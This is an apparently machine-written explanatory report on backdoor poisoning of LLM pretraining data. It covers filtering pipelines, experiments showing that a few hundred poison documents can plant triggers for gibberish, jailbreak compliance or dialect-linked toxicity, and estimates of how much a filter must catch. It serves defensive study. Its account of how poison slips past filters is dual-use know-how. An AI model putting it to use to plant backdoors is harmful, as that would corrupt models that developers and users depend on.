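# Harmful Backdoor Payloads and the Toxicity and Safety Filtering of Pretraining Text

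## How pretraining text is filtered, and where a payload becomes visible

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The public web is the obvious place to do this to large language models, because developers take most of their training text from it and almost anyone can add to it. Before training, developers run the text through programs that discard broken pages, spam and copies, and sometimes also pornography, abuse or dangerous technical material. An attacker's text has to get through this filtering, and its chances depend a good deal on what it must contain to change the model's behavior as intended.

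Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers use much smaller collections of instructions, example answers and human preferences to train it to act as an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that companies often check and curate post-training data by hand, but nobody can verify a pretraining corpus document by document.

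A poison document is one that someone places in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The payload is the behaviour or belief that the attacker wants to teach. Many payloads are backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a string of characters or a situation. Other payloads need no trigger and affect every user. Researchers measure the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, the share of training tokens that comes from poison documents.

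In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and mixed in documents that taught it to switch from English to German (the payload) after a certain string (the trigger). They then measured how often the model switched when the trigger was present, how often it stayed in English when the trigger was absent, and how often it stayed in English after a similar-looking string. Ordinary testing misses this kind of backdoor because evaluators who don't know the trigger have no reason to type it. The payload is also neither offensive nor dangerous, so a filter for insults would have nothing to detect in a page that passes from English into German, although a filter that keeps only English pages might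 remove it.

### One page, stage by stage

Suppose a gardening blog has a post on how to store and mix pesticides safely. A menu, a cookie notice and some adverts surround the post, and a few reader comments appear below it. An attacker wrote one of the comments, which claims that a certain brand of sprayer is more reliable than its rival.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) stresses that no single pipeline is best for everyone, because each one makes trade-offs between clean text, scale, diversity and the computing power required. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives an unusually full public account of filtering, including the number of documents left after each step.

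They began by extracting text from 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that stores each page as HTML. Extraction software strips out the code and tries to keep the main text without the menus, headers and footers. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that a model trained on text from a careful extractor outscored one trained on Common Crawl's own plain-text files, which retain too much menu and boilerplate text. Extraction uses a page's layout and ignores its meaning. It removes the menu from the gardening page but keeps most comments, which usually sit in the HTML as ordinary text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, observed that Common Crawl saves a page before the scripts that load adverts have run, so the adverts were never in the archived copy.

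The next filters check the page's address and language. A blocklist removes known spam and adult sites by web address, regardless of what each page contains. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, this step cut 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. A small classifier estimates the probability that the text is English. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored 0.65 or more. About 40% of crawled documents reach that score, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), the follow-up project that processed the remaining 60%.

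Quality filters come next, using rules and classifiers to remove malformed, repetitive or low-value text, whatever its subject. The simplest rules count features of the text. The *Olmo 3* developers dropped pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves, or contained stock spam phrases. Together with the address and language checks, these rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, a loss of 84.6%. Most of the crawl is therefore removed early, and mostly because of its form. Rules about form can also affect which subjects remain. C4, an older corpus that developers still mix into newer ones, left out every document with a curly bracket, a character common in ordinary source code.

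Some pipelines add a statistical test based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) ),

so a perplexity of 100 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1% on (geometric) average. Random characters score high and fluent prose scores low. The makers of a corpus called CC-100, Penedo and colleagues report, kept only text with low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia. That is a test of resemblance to encyclopaedia prose, and a plainly written comment about sprayers is not especially surprising.

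Deduplication compares each page with all the others. The *Olmo 3* team removed exact copies, which cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents, then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which removed another 14% of the text. They found near-copies with MinHash, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that similar documents tend to have numbers in common. FineWeb's version gives each document 112 numbers in 14 buckets of eight and counts two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one bucket. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their five-word sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% at *s* = 0.75 and almost 100% at 0.9.

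The scope of deduplication affects how many copies of a poisoned page can remain. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each of their 96 snapshots separately because deduplicating across all of them gave worse models, so a page that stays online can recur across snapshots. *Olmo 3* ran exact matching over the whole pool and kept one copy of each document. The order of filtering steps also varies. In *CuraWeb*, exact deduplication came before the address blocklist and cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

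A learned quality classifier scores the remaining text by how closely it resembles examples the developers chose as good. For *Olmo 3*, the good examples were question-and-answer sets, simple explanations and chatbot conversations, and the bad examples were 30 gigabytes of general web text. The score does not measure whether the claim about sprayers is true. A separate classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics and adult content. The team ranked pages by quality within each topic, which gave 480 bins, and sampled the better bins more heavily. The final mix included 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool. The sampling repeated text from the best bins, so a poison document in one of them would be repeated too.

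Pipelines differ most over filters for content in the everyday sense. A toxicity filter is a word list or classifier that removes insulting, hateful or sexually explicit text. A hazardous-content filter removes text on dangerous subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple rules, by address or by profanity, that remove only a small amount of harmful content. The web stages of *Olmo 3* fit that description, with an adult-site blocklist and no toxicity classifier. Other developers go further:

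- For the multilingual model in *Apertus* (2025), developers scored pages in nine languages and removed the most toxic 5% in each.
- The pipeline in *JT-Safe* (2025) has one model that filters by subject (pornography, politics, illegality, advertising) and a separate model for text quality.
- The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a model that searches for text its developers' policies prohibit.
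- For the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers filtered sexual content and personal data, and left the detection of specific individual harms to future work.

Such filters have trouble with documents like the pesticide post. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a safety classifier that had marked 4.7% of documents as harmful. Of 975 documents that the classifier had placed in its severe range, the auditors confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The false positives, meaning acceptable documents that a filter removes or flags, were typically spam, domain-registration lookups, source code and safety data sheets. The project used the scores to choose which pages to annotate, so a mistake did little harm. A developer who used the same scores to delete pages would lose a lot of harmless technical writing, and would lose more with every attempt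 to raise recall, the share of unwanted documents that a filter removes.

A few developers add a rewriting stage, in which a language model paraphrases web pages before training. This also removes some poison, though that is not its purpose. When Graf and colleagues put several kinds of planted text through rewriting, it removed the signal from gibberish and from text that teaches a model to repeat its instructions, but left about two-thirds of the planted preference claims intact.

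### Harmful words, harmful subjects, harmful effects

A filter might react to harmful words, a harmful subject, or a harmful effect on a model trained on the text. Text can easily have one of these without the others. A furious post about a football referee uses harmful words on a harmless subject. A laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen has a harmful subject but no harmful words. The comment about sprayers has neither, but it is meant to bias the advice a model gives to everyone who asks.

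Word lists and toxicity classifiers filter documents by their wording, while hazardous-content filters and, more loosely, topic classifiers and address blocklists filter them by subject. None of the standard stages filters documents by their effect on the trained model, mainly because that effect also depends on how many other documents teach the same thing and on what post-training does afterwards. A trigger string in a single document is just an odd string, and the filters score documents one at a time, before training.

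Developers do measure how filtering affects models, but they do so by comparing benchmark scores for whole versions of a dataset. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 small models of 1.71 billion parameters each, using about 80,000 GPU-hours. They trained two models on each version of their dataset and averaged the scores. This works well for testing whether a punctuation rule helps, but it cannot trace a harmful behavior to one page among billions. A backdoor would not change the scores at all unless its trigger happened to occur in a test question.

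Developers built quality filters to remove text that makes models worse in general, and Graf and colleagues note that these filters were not designed to detect adversarial insertions.

A filter could flag unusual text instead of trying to predict the text's effect on a model, on the theory that poison must differ somehow from the data around it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small test of this idea, with 100 poison examples mixed into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The test used three text-anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of the mixture, and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are poison; a perfect score is 1) and still missed most of the poison. The results do not carry over to web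 text, because this was fine-tuning data on one narrow subject and the payload was the extraction of other contributors' data. If anything, the test favoured the detectors, since poison made up nearly 2% of the data and the benign examples were all of one type.

### The experiment of Zhang and colleagues

Finding out whether a model will learn a payload requires training a model on it. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch to test this in October 2024, and most later work on poisoned pretraining uses their design as its reference point.

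They used the public code of OLMo, an earlier generation of the *Olmo 3* family, to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The training text was 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the original OLMo corpus, or about 5% of Dolma. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, and scattered the poison documents at random positions. They assumed an attacker who can add documents with any content but cannot choose when the model sees them, does not know the model's architecture, and has no access to post-training.

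All the poison documents imitate chats between a user and an assistant, because the researchers wanted the payload to show up in a finished chatbot. They wrote the chats in the formats of five existing assistants. None matches OLMo's own post-training format, which an attacker would not know in advance. Each poisoned model received one payload.

| Payload | Content of the poison documents | Trigger | Test after post-training |
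|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The assistant answers with random characters | Yes | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 under another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Context extraction | The assistant repeats the user's message word for word | Yes | Share of the prompt that the model repeats, taking the best of ten attempts |
| Jailbreaking | The assistant complies with a harmful request | Yes | Share of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests, with a safety classifier as judge |
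| Belief manipulation | The assistant favours one product over another, or gives the wrong answer to a factual comparison | No | Whether the model finds the planted preference more probable than its reverse, on questions it has not seen |

Post-training used no poisoned data. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. This used a public helpfulness dataset and a safety dataset from which the researchers had removed unsafe answers. The models were then trained on the same data with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. An attack counted as persistent if its effect was still measurable after both steps, compared with models that had seen no poison. For denial of service, the team also trained models at lower poisoning rates, down to 0.0001%. Pretraining stopped at about 5% of a full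 OLMo run for all models, so Zhang and colleagues call the work an approximation of industrial pretraining.

The argument that a 0.1% poisoning rate is practical relies on Wikipedia. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just as its archive is created. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's training data, so those edits could reach up to 0.27% of the corpus. The estimate depends heavily on the corpus. In the *Olmo 3* mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens, and the same edits would come to roughly 0.003%. To poison 0.1% of that mix, an attacker would need to use the open web, where the text would have to pass through all the filters described above.

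The experiment did not test whether filters would catch the poison. The researchers added it after the surrounding text had been through Dolma's cleaning, which for web text includes quality rules, toxicity filters and deduplication. In the paper's closing discussion, they conjecture that the context extraction and belief manipulation documents would probably pass most filters, because they are in English and have none of the usual artefacts, such as leftover HTML. Toxicity filters might catch some of the jailbreaking examples, and perplexity filters might catch the gibberish. Much would depend on where the attacker placed the text, since OLMo's developers, for instance, had not filtered Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

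They tested none of this and asked others to do so. Parts of it look optimistic about the attacker's chances, at least for the documents they used. Graf and colleagues consider the visible user-and-assistant layout easy to filter. Deduplication is another obstacle. The belief-manipulation set has 100 comparisons with 40 training questions each, so 4,000 questions fill 100 million tokens, or about 25,000 tokens per question. Each question must have recurred many times, and unless the answers varied a great deal, a near-duplicate filter would have removed much of the set, whatever it claimed.

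## Gibberish: a payload with no harmful words

The simplest payload researchers have planted in a language model is denial of service, in which the trigger makes the model reply with random characters. The name comes from attacks that make a website unreachable. An attacker could put the trigger on web pages that a chatbot looks up, and the chatbot would fail whenever one of those pages entered its prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that a publisher might do this to its own pages to stop chatbots from using its copyrighted text.

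To teach this behaviour, a poison document has to show nonsense after the trigger. In the chats that Zhang and colleagues wrote, each answer to the trigger was a different string of 256 random bytes. These chats contain no insults or dangerous subjects for toxicity and hazardous-content filters to detect. Quality filters are more likely to catch them, because random characters are likely to fail symbol counts, language checks and perplexity tests.

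With 0.1% of their training tokens poisoned, the models almost always answered triggered prompts with gibberish (up to 100% of the time), even after both steps of post-training. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of unpoisoned models. When the team repeated pretraining at lower poisoning rates, 0.01% gave similar results to 0.1% at every model size, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. They tested lower rates only for gibberish, the strongest of their four attacks, because each extra rate meant pretraining all the models again.

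All of these models saw the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether an attacker needs to poison 0.001% of the corpus or about a million tokens regardless of corpus size. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the attacker would have to write 100 million tokens of poison in the first case and still only about one million in the second.

### Number or rate

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this by enlarging the corpus while keeping the number of poison documents fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching training text to model size, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they placed 100, 250 or 500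 poison documents at random positions in the corpus, and they ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

Each poison document in this study contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 unseen text openings with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly degraded.

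The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference.

The number of documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts that show some scatter at 250 documents. The 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, and the two larger models at 55 to 60%. The smallest started at about 75% and ended with the weakest effect. With 500 documents, all four curves rose together and finished close to one another. The minimum that works seems to be near 250, where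 chance matters more.

The results also fit the earlier experiment. At 1,680 tokens per document, the failed attack used about 168,000 tokens and the successful one 420,000. Zhang and colleagues reported a clear effect at one million tokens but not at 100,000. The comparison is loose, because the two teams wrote different kinds of document and only Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training.

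Souly and colleagues checked the finding on a second payload, the backdoor that switches Pythia from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poison samples switched language about equally often. Models needed more poison samples when many of the samples fell into the same batch (the group of texts a model processes before each update). The team guesses that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. This would rarely hinder an attacker on the open web, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus almost never share a batch.

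They also fitted formulas to their results. In one experiment they taught GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, the same switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For *n* training examples, of which *β* were poison, the best simple fit was

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*).

At a fixed success rate, *β* grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is extremely slow. By this formula, the attacker needs only about five more poison examples when *n* goes from 1,000 to 100,000. In the Pythia experiments, the fit did not depend on corpus size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so these formulas describe what they measured but are a poor basis for predicting what happens with trillions of tokens.

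### Damage without the trigger

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, and this damage does depend on the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied it with models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They used two kinds of poison, gibberish and a switch from English to French, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They did not measure whether the trigger worked, so their theory gives no number of documents to set against 250. If ε is the poisoning rate, they define the damage as

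Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text) / (perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1,

and they found that Δ is close to C·ε^*a*, where *a* is usually not a whole number.

This is surprising because a simple argument predicts *a* = 2. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the loss on clean text plus ε times the loss on poison. A small ε moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, which gives ε². Any other exponent means one of the argument's smoothness assumptions fails.

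Halder and colleagues propose that the cause is that rare examples carry a large share of the information in language data. They argue that a finite training time limits the influence of extreme examples. A looser limit keeps more of the rare clean information but also gives the poison more influence, and the balance between the two can produce a fractional exponent. They prove this for a simplified regression problem and offer it as a hypothesis for language models.

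In the regression problem, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. When data is plentiful, clean examples outnumber the poison everywhere and dilute it. When each parameter has only a handful of clean examples, a single poison example can dominate them, and the poison rate only determines how many parameters are hit. With one typical setting for how common extreme examples are, the damage Δ is proportional to the poison rate ε when data is plentiful and to the square root of ε when it is scarce. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold with plentiful data, but only tenfold with scarce data.

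A trigger resembles the second case because clean text almost never contains it, so adding more clean text gives the model little that contradicts the poison. This may be why the number Souly and colleagues found hardly changes with corpus size, although Halder and colleagues do not make that connection.

The theory does limit the claim that only the number of poisoned documents matters. In the language-model experiments, sensitivity to poison changed with model size and stage of training as well as with the poisoning rate. A fixed 250 documents make up a smaller share of a larger corpus, so their general damage should fade while the backdoor keeps working. In Souly and colleagues' tests, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all seven benchmarks where they compared the two, which suggests that there is already little damage to notice. The power law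 may not hold at such low rates, since Halder and colleagues used higher ones and caution against extending it to arbitrarily small ε.

### How much a filter has to catch

A near-constant number gives defenders a simple calculation:

surviving poison documents = documents that arrive × (1 − recall).

If N poisoned documents arrive, a filter needs a recall of at least 1 − 250/N to let through at most 250. But the attack worked with 250, so a defender would want to let through fewer. The largest number that failed in the experiments was 100.

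| Poison documents that arrive | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

If the attacker writes ten times as many documents, the share that the filter misses has to fall tenfold for the same number to get through. Producing the extra documents takes little effort if the attacker can publish pages automatically, but to catch them the developer usually has to discard more of the acceptable text.

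This drawback is smaller for gibberish than for most payloads. Developers want to remove incoherent text whether or not anyone planted it, so they have reason to filter it aggressively. But they can't delete all high-perplexity text, because tables, source code, formulas and text in other languages can also have high perplexity under a model of English prose. Souly and colleagues note that searching for high-perplexity tokens can raise false alarms because real data contains many anomalies.

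The calculation also assumes that each document has the same independent chance of being caught. Poison documents from one attacker tend to share a design, so a filter may remove nearly all of them or nearly none. A recall of 97.5% on a mixed test set of unwanted pages is therefore a poor guide to how many documents from a particular attack the filter would catch. A developer could get a better figure by running harmless imitations of the poison through the real pipeline and counting how many get through. Graf and colleagues built the HALFLIFE analysis to make this kind of count by following inserted text through crawling, extraction and filtering.

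### Why 250 applies only to gibberish

Gibberish is easy to learn. The model only has to recognise the trigger, not acquire a skill, and any random output counts as success. Souly and colleagues say they explored a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviours may need more data. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for payloads such as writing faulty code and bypassing safety training, which earlier work found harder to plant.

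Even the German payload may have needed more. In one Pythia experiment, the switch became reliable after four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,100 sequences at 1,024 per batch. Packing poison into whole batches wastes some of it, so this figure is probably too high for scattered documents, but it shows how much the number can depend on the set-up. A harder payload may need many more. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a payload aimed at AI agents and reports average single-attempt success rates between zero and about 16% in experiments at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. That rate is hundreds of times what 250 documents represent in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus.

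The number of documents is also an unreliable measure of how much text an attacker can poison. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee that one page is included in the training data could simply make that page longer.

The 72 models also never went through post-training. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the German backdoor almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but with a million or more poisoned tokens, and their post-training data didn't target gibberish. The Pythia test was harsher in one respect, because it trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the payload could do that only by luck. Neither result shows whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot.

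### An easy payload to measure and to notice

Researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. A pretrained model with no safety training will often continue a harmful request with harmful text, so researchers can't detect a backdoor for harmful answers until post-training has taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues studied that payload only in fine-tuning. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage of training, so they could check for it repeatedly during a single pretraining run.

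The same abnormality makes the poison easy to notice, as a rough calculation shows. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents came from a vocabulary of about 200,000, and no model can predict a uniformly random choice among that many options with an average loss below ln 200,000, or about 12.2. A typical document had 650 such tokens, for a total loss of about 7,900. The model's own tokeniser split the average document into 1,680 tokens, so even if the ordinary opening added no loss, the average would be about 4.7 per token, a perplexity of about 110. The models' normal continuations in the same study mostly had perplexities between 10 and 50. A real filter's model would probably give the poison a higher perplexity than this estimate, which assumes a model that expects random tokens.

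Neither team ran its gibberish through a filter, so filters' recall on it is unmeasured. Rewriting web pages before training would remove most of what the attack depends on, as Graf and colleagues found. The attack may have a better chance in sources that get lighter cleaning than web pages, as Wikipedia did in Dolma.

The strongest evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs is therefore for gibberish, which ordinary cleaning seems likely to stop. The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach training, so an attacker using gibberish might have to publish many times that number. Planted preferences survive rewriting better, but Zhang and colleagues tested them only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which does not show how low a rate would be enough.

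## Toxic and hateful text

Developers have no use for gibberish, so they lose little by filtering it strictly. Hateful text is a more awkward case. The obvious way to teach a model to demean a group of people is to train it on text that demeans them, which toxicity filters are designed to remove. But the filters miss a good deal of hateful text, and developers do not run them on every source, so this payload may not be as hard to get into a corpus as it first appears.

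The pretraining experiments described so far did not include a payload of this kind. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning.

### A dialect as the trigger

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine used a dialect, African American Vernacular English, as the trigger instead of a special word or string. Each poisoned example paired a prompt in the dialect with a toxic answer built on one of ten stereotypes about African Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the poisoned examples, and the clean examples came from Dolly-15k, a public set of instructions and answers.

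The team mixed 4, 40 or 200 poison examples into about 4,000 clean ones (0.1%, 1% and 5%), and 50, 100 or 200 into 15,000 (0.33%, 0.66% and 1.31%). They then fine-tuned models that had already been through post-training, mainly the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The experiment therefore tested poisoned instruction data rather than pretraining data, and the team did not put the poison through any filter.

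Each model answered prompts in the dialect and the same prompts in standard American English. Detoxify, an open classifier of toxic language, scored the answers. Each cell below gives the score for dialect prompts first and for standard English second (higher is more toxic).

| Clean examples | Poison examples | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
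| about 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| about 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| about 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 14.5 / 4.9 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

At the highest poisoning rates, the effect on toxicity is large and mostly confined to dialect prompts. At lower rates, the results are much less consistent than the paper's conclusions suggest. Abbas and colleagues write that even minimal poison raises toxicity for dialect prompts and that larger models are more vulnerable. But in four of its six poisoned versions, the 3-billion-parameter model had lower toxicity scores on dialect prompts than it did with no poison. With 200 poison examples among 15,000, the smaller Llama scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4.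 The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these jumps may be noise. The 15,000-example series also has no unpoisoned baseline. Mistral, whose results are in an appendix, shows the steadiest rise.

The team also had GPT-4o judge whether answers to dialect prompts contained any of the ten stereotypes. It found them in 72% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama at 5% poison. For Mistral and a small Qwen model, the share was between 32% and 50% at every poisoning rate, even 0.1%, but the appendix tables don't include the share for the clean versions, so how much of this the poison caused is unclear. GPT-4o had also written the poison, so it was not a fully independent judge.

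Poisoned models also began to produce racial slurs when asked for racist text, often on the first attempt, whereas the clean models refused. The poison contained no slurs. Abbas and colleagues infer that it weakened the models' safeguards, so that they produced abuse learned in pretraining. That seems plausible, but earlier work they cite found that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, even with harmless data. The paper describes its clean comparison models as the pretrained ones. If those had not gone through the same fine-tuning on Dolly, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the poison from that of fine-tuning.

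A dialect is an unusually harmful backdoor trigger because its speakers activate it by writing normally, while an evaluator who tests only in standard English may not notice it.

Several poisoned models received low toxicity scores from Detoxify, although GPT-4o found stereotypes in their answers. Abbas and colleagues conclude that Detoxify responds to offensive wording and misses prejudice in polite sentences. It would probably miss the same kind of prejudice in training text. It is unclear how much of their own poison it would miss, because the methods section describes the answers as toxic, while the conclusion states that the examples had no explicit toxic content.

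### How a toxicity filter works

The oldest method is a word list. C4 excludes every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. This rule takes little compute and is easy to audit, but it ignores context, so a single listed word removes a sexual health guide or a novel, while a hateful page that avoids the listed words stays.

A trained classifier weighs many words together. For *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, in which people labelled online comments as toxic, severely toxic, threatening, insulting, obscene or hateful towards an identity. They used FastText, a fast and simple method that in this case scores single words and pairs of adjacent words. The "hate" classifier treats every labelled comment as a positive example, except those labelled only as obscene. The "NSFW" ("not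 safe for work") classifier treats obscene comments as positives and everything else as negatives. Because all its examples are comments, it learns to detect abuse that mentions sex, and Soldaini and colleagues note that it does not filter sexual content in general.

The filter splits each web page into sentences, scores each sentence from 0 to 1 with both classifiers, and deletes only the sentences that score above a threshold. If a poison document consisted of harmless prompts and abusive answers, a filter like this would tend to delete the answers and keep the prompts, so the trigger would no longer be paired with them. C4's rule would delete the whole page if any answer contained a listed word.

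Soldaini and colleagues compared two thresholds for filtering toxic text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the data, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9%, roughly five times as much. If these shares hold for tokens, the filter would delete 55 to 73 billion tokens from a one-trillion-token web corpus at the first setting and 291 to 349 billion at the second. The extra 240 to 280 billion or so tokens all scored below 0.4, so the classifiers rated them as more likely clean than toxic.

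The scores explain why the gap is so large. Most sentences score close to 0 or close to 1, with little in between. On Reddit comments, Soldaini and colleagues found, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 gives much the same result. A threshold of 0.0004 falls inside the lower cluster and starts to remove ordinary text. (The paper's datasheet gives a share of only 1.01% for the 0.4 setting, perhaps because it counts over a different base.)

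They chose a threshold of 0.4, although the strict setting generally did better on benchmarks in test runs with 1.2-billion-parameter models. The toxicity, quality and duplicate filters removed mostly different text, so their losses added up, and the strict setting would have left the corpus short of its target size. That size target in effect determined the threshold a poison document would have had to pass.

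### Text about harm and text meant to harm

Newer classifiers try to distinguish pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic classes. For example, a history of race riots is topical, and a page that urges readers to attack a minority is toxic. The paper applies these classes separately to hate and violence, "ideological harm" (mostly misinformation and bias), sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm.

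They wrote a long prompt that made GPT-4o apply these definitions, and tested it on 491 pages that two specialists had labelled by hand. They then used the prompt to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. GPT-4o is too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on about a quarter of a million of the labelled pages. It has 149 million parameters and classifies each page separately for each of the five kinds of harm.

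The table compares these tools' performance with that of Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

| Classifier | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 491 pages labelled by hand | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o prompt | same pages | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o prompt, hate and violence only | same pages | 0.73 | 0.61 |
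| HarmFormer | pages labelled by the GPT-4o prompt | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| HarmFormer, hate and violence only | same pages | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Perspective API | 1,680 sentences from an OpenAI moderation set | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | same sentences | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| HarmFormer | same sentences | 0.64 | 0.84 |

HarmFormer's strong results on sexual content (precision 0.92, recall 0.88) raise its overall scores considerably. On hate and violence, the category most relevant to the payload in this section, its recall is only 0.44, so it misses more than half of the toxic pages. Its true recall may be even lower, because the test labels came from the GPT-4o prompt, which found only 61% of the hateful pages that the specialists had marked. At a recall of 0.44, the filter would less than double the number of documents that an attacker has to publish.

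Precision on a test set also says little about precision on the web, where toxic pages are rare. The moderation set contains 522 toxic sentences and 1,158 others. A precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84 on that mixture mean that HarmFormer wrongly flagged about 247 of the 1,158, or 21%. In a corpus where only 4% of items are toxic, the same error rates would give

precision = (0.84 × 0.04) / (0.84 × 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14,

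or about one correct removal in seven. Real web pages should be easier than this, since moderation sets tend to include borderline sentences and most web pages are about nothing sensitive at all. But the direction of the change holds for any filter: the rarer the unwanted text, the larger the share of its removals that are mistakes.

### What the filters remove by mistake

Mendu and colleagues also used their prompt to estimate how much harmful text existing corpora contain.

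| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence, toxic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hate and violence, topical | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Sexual content, toxic | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

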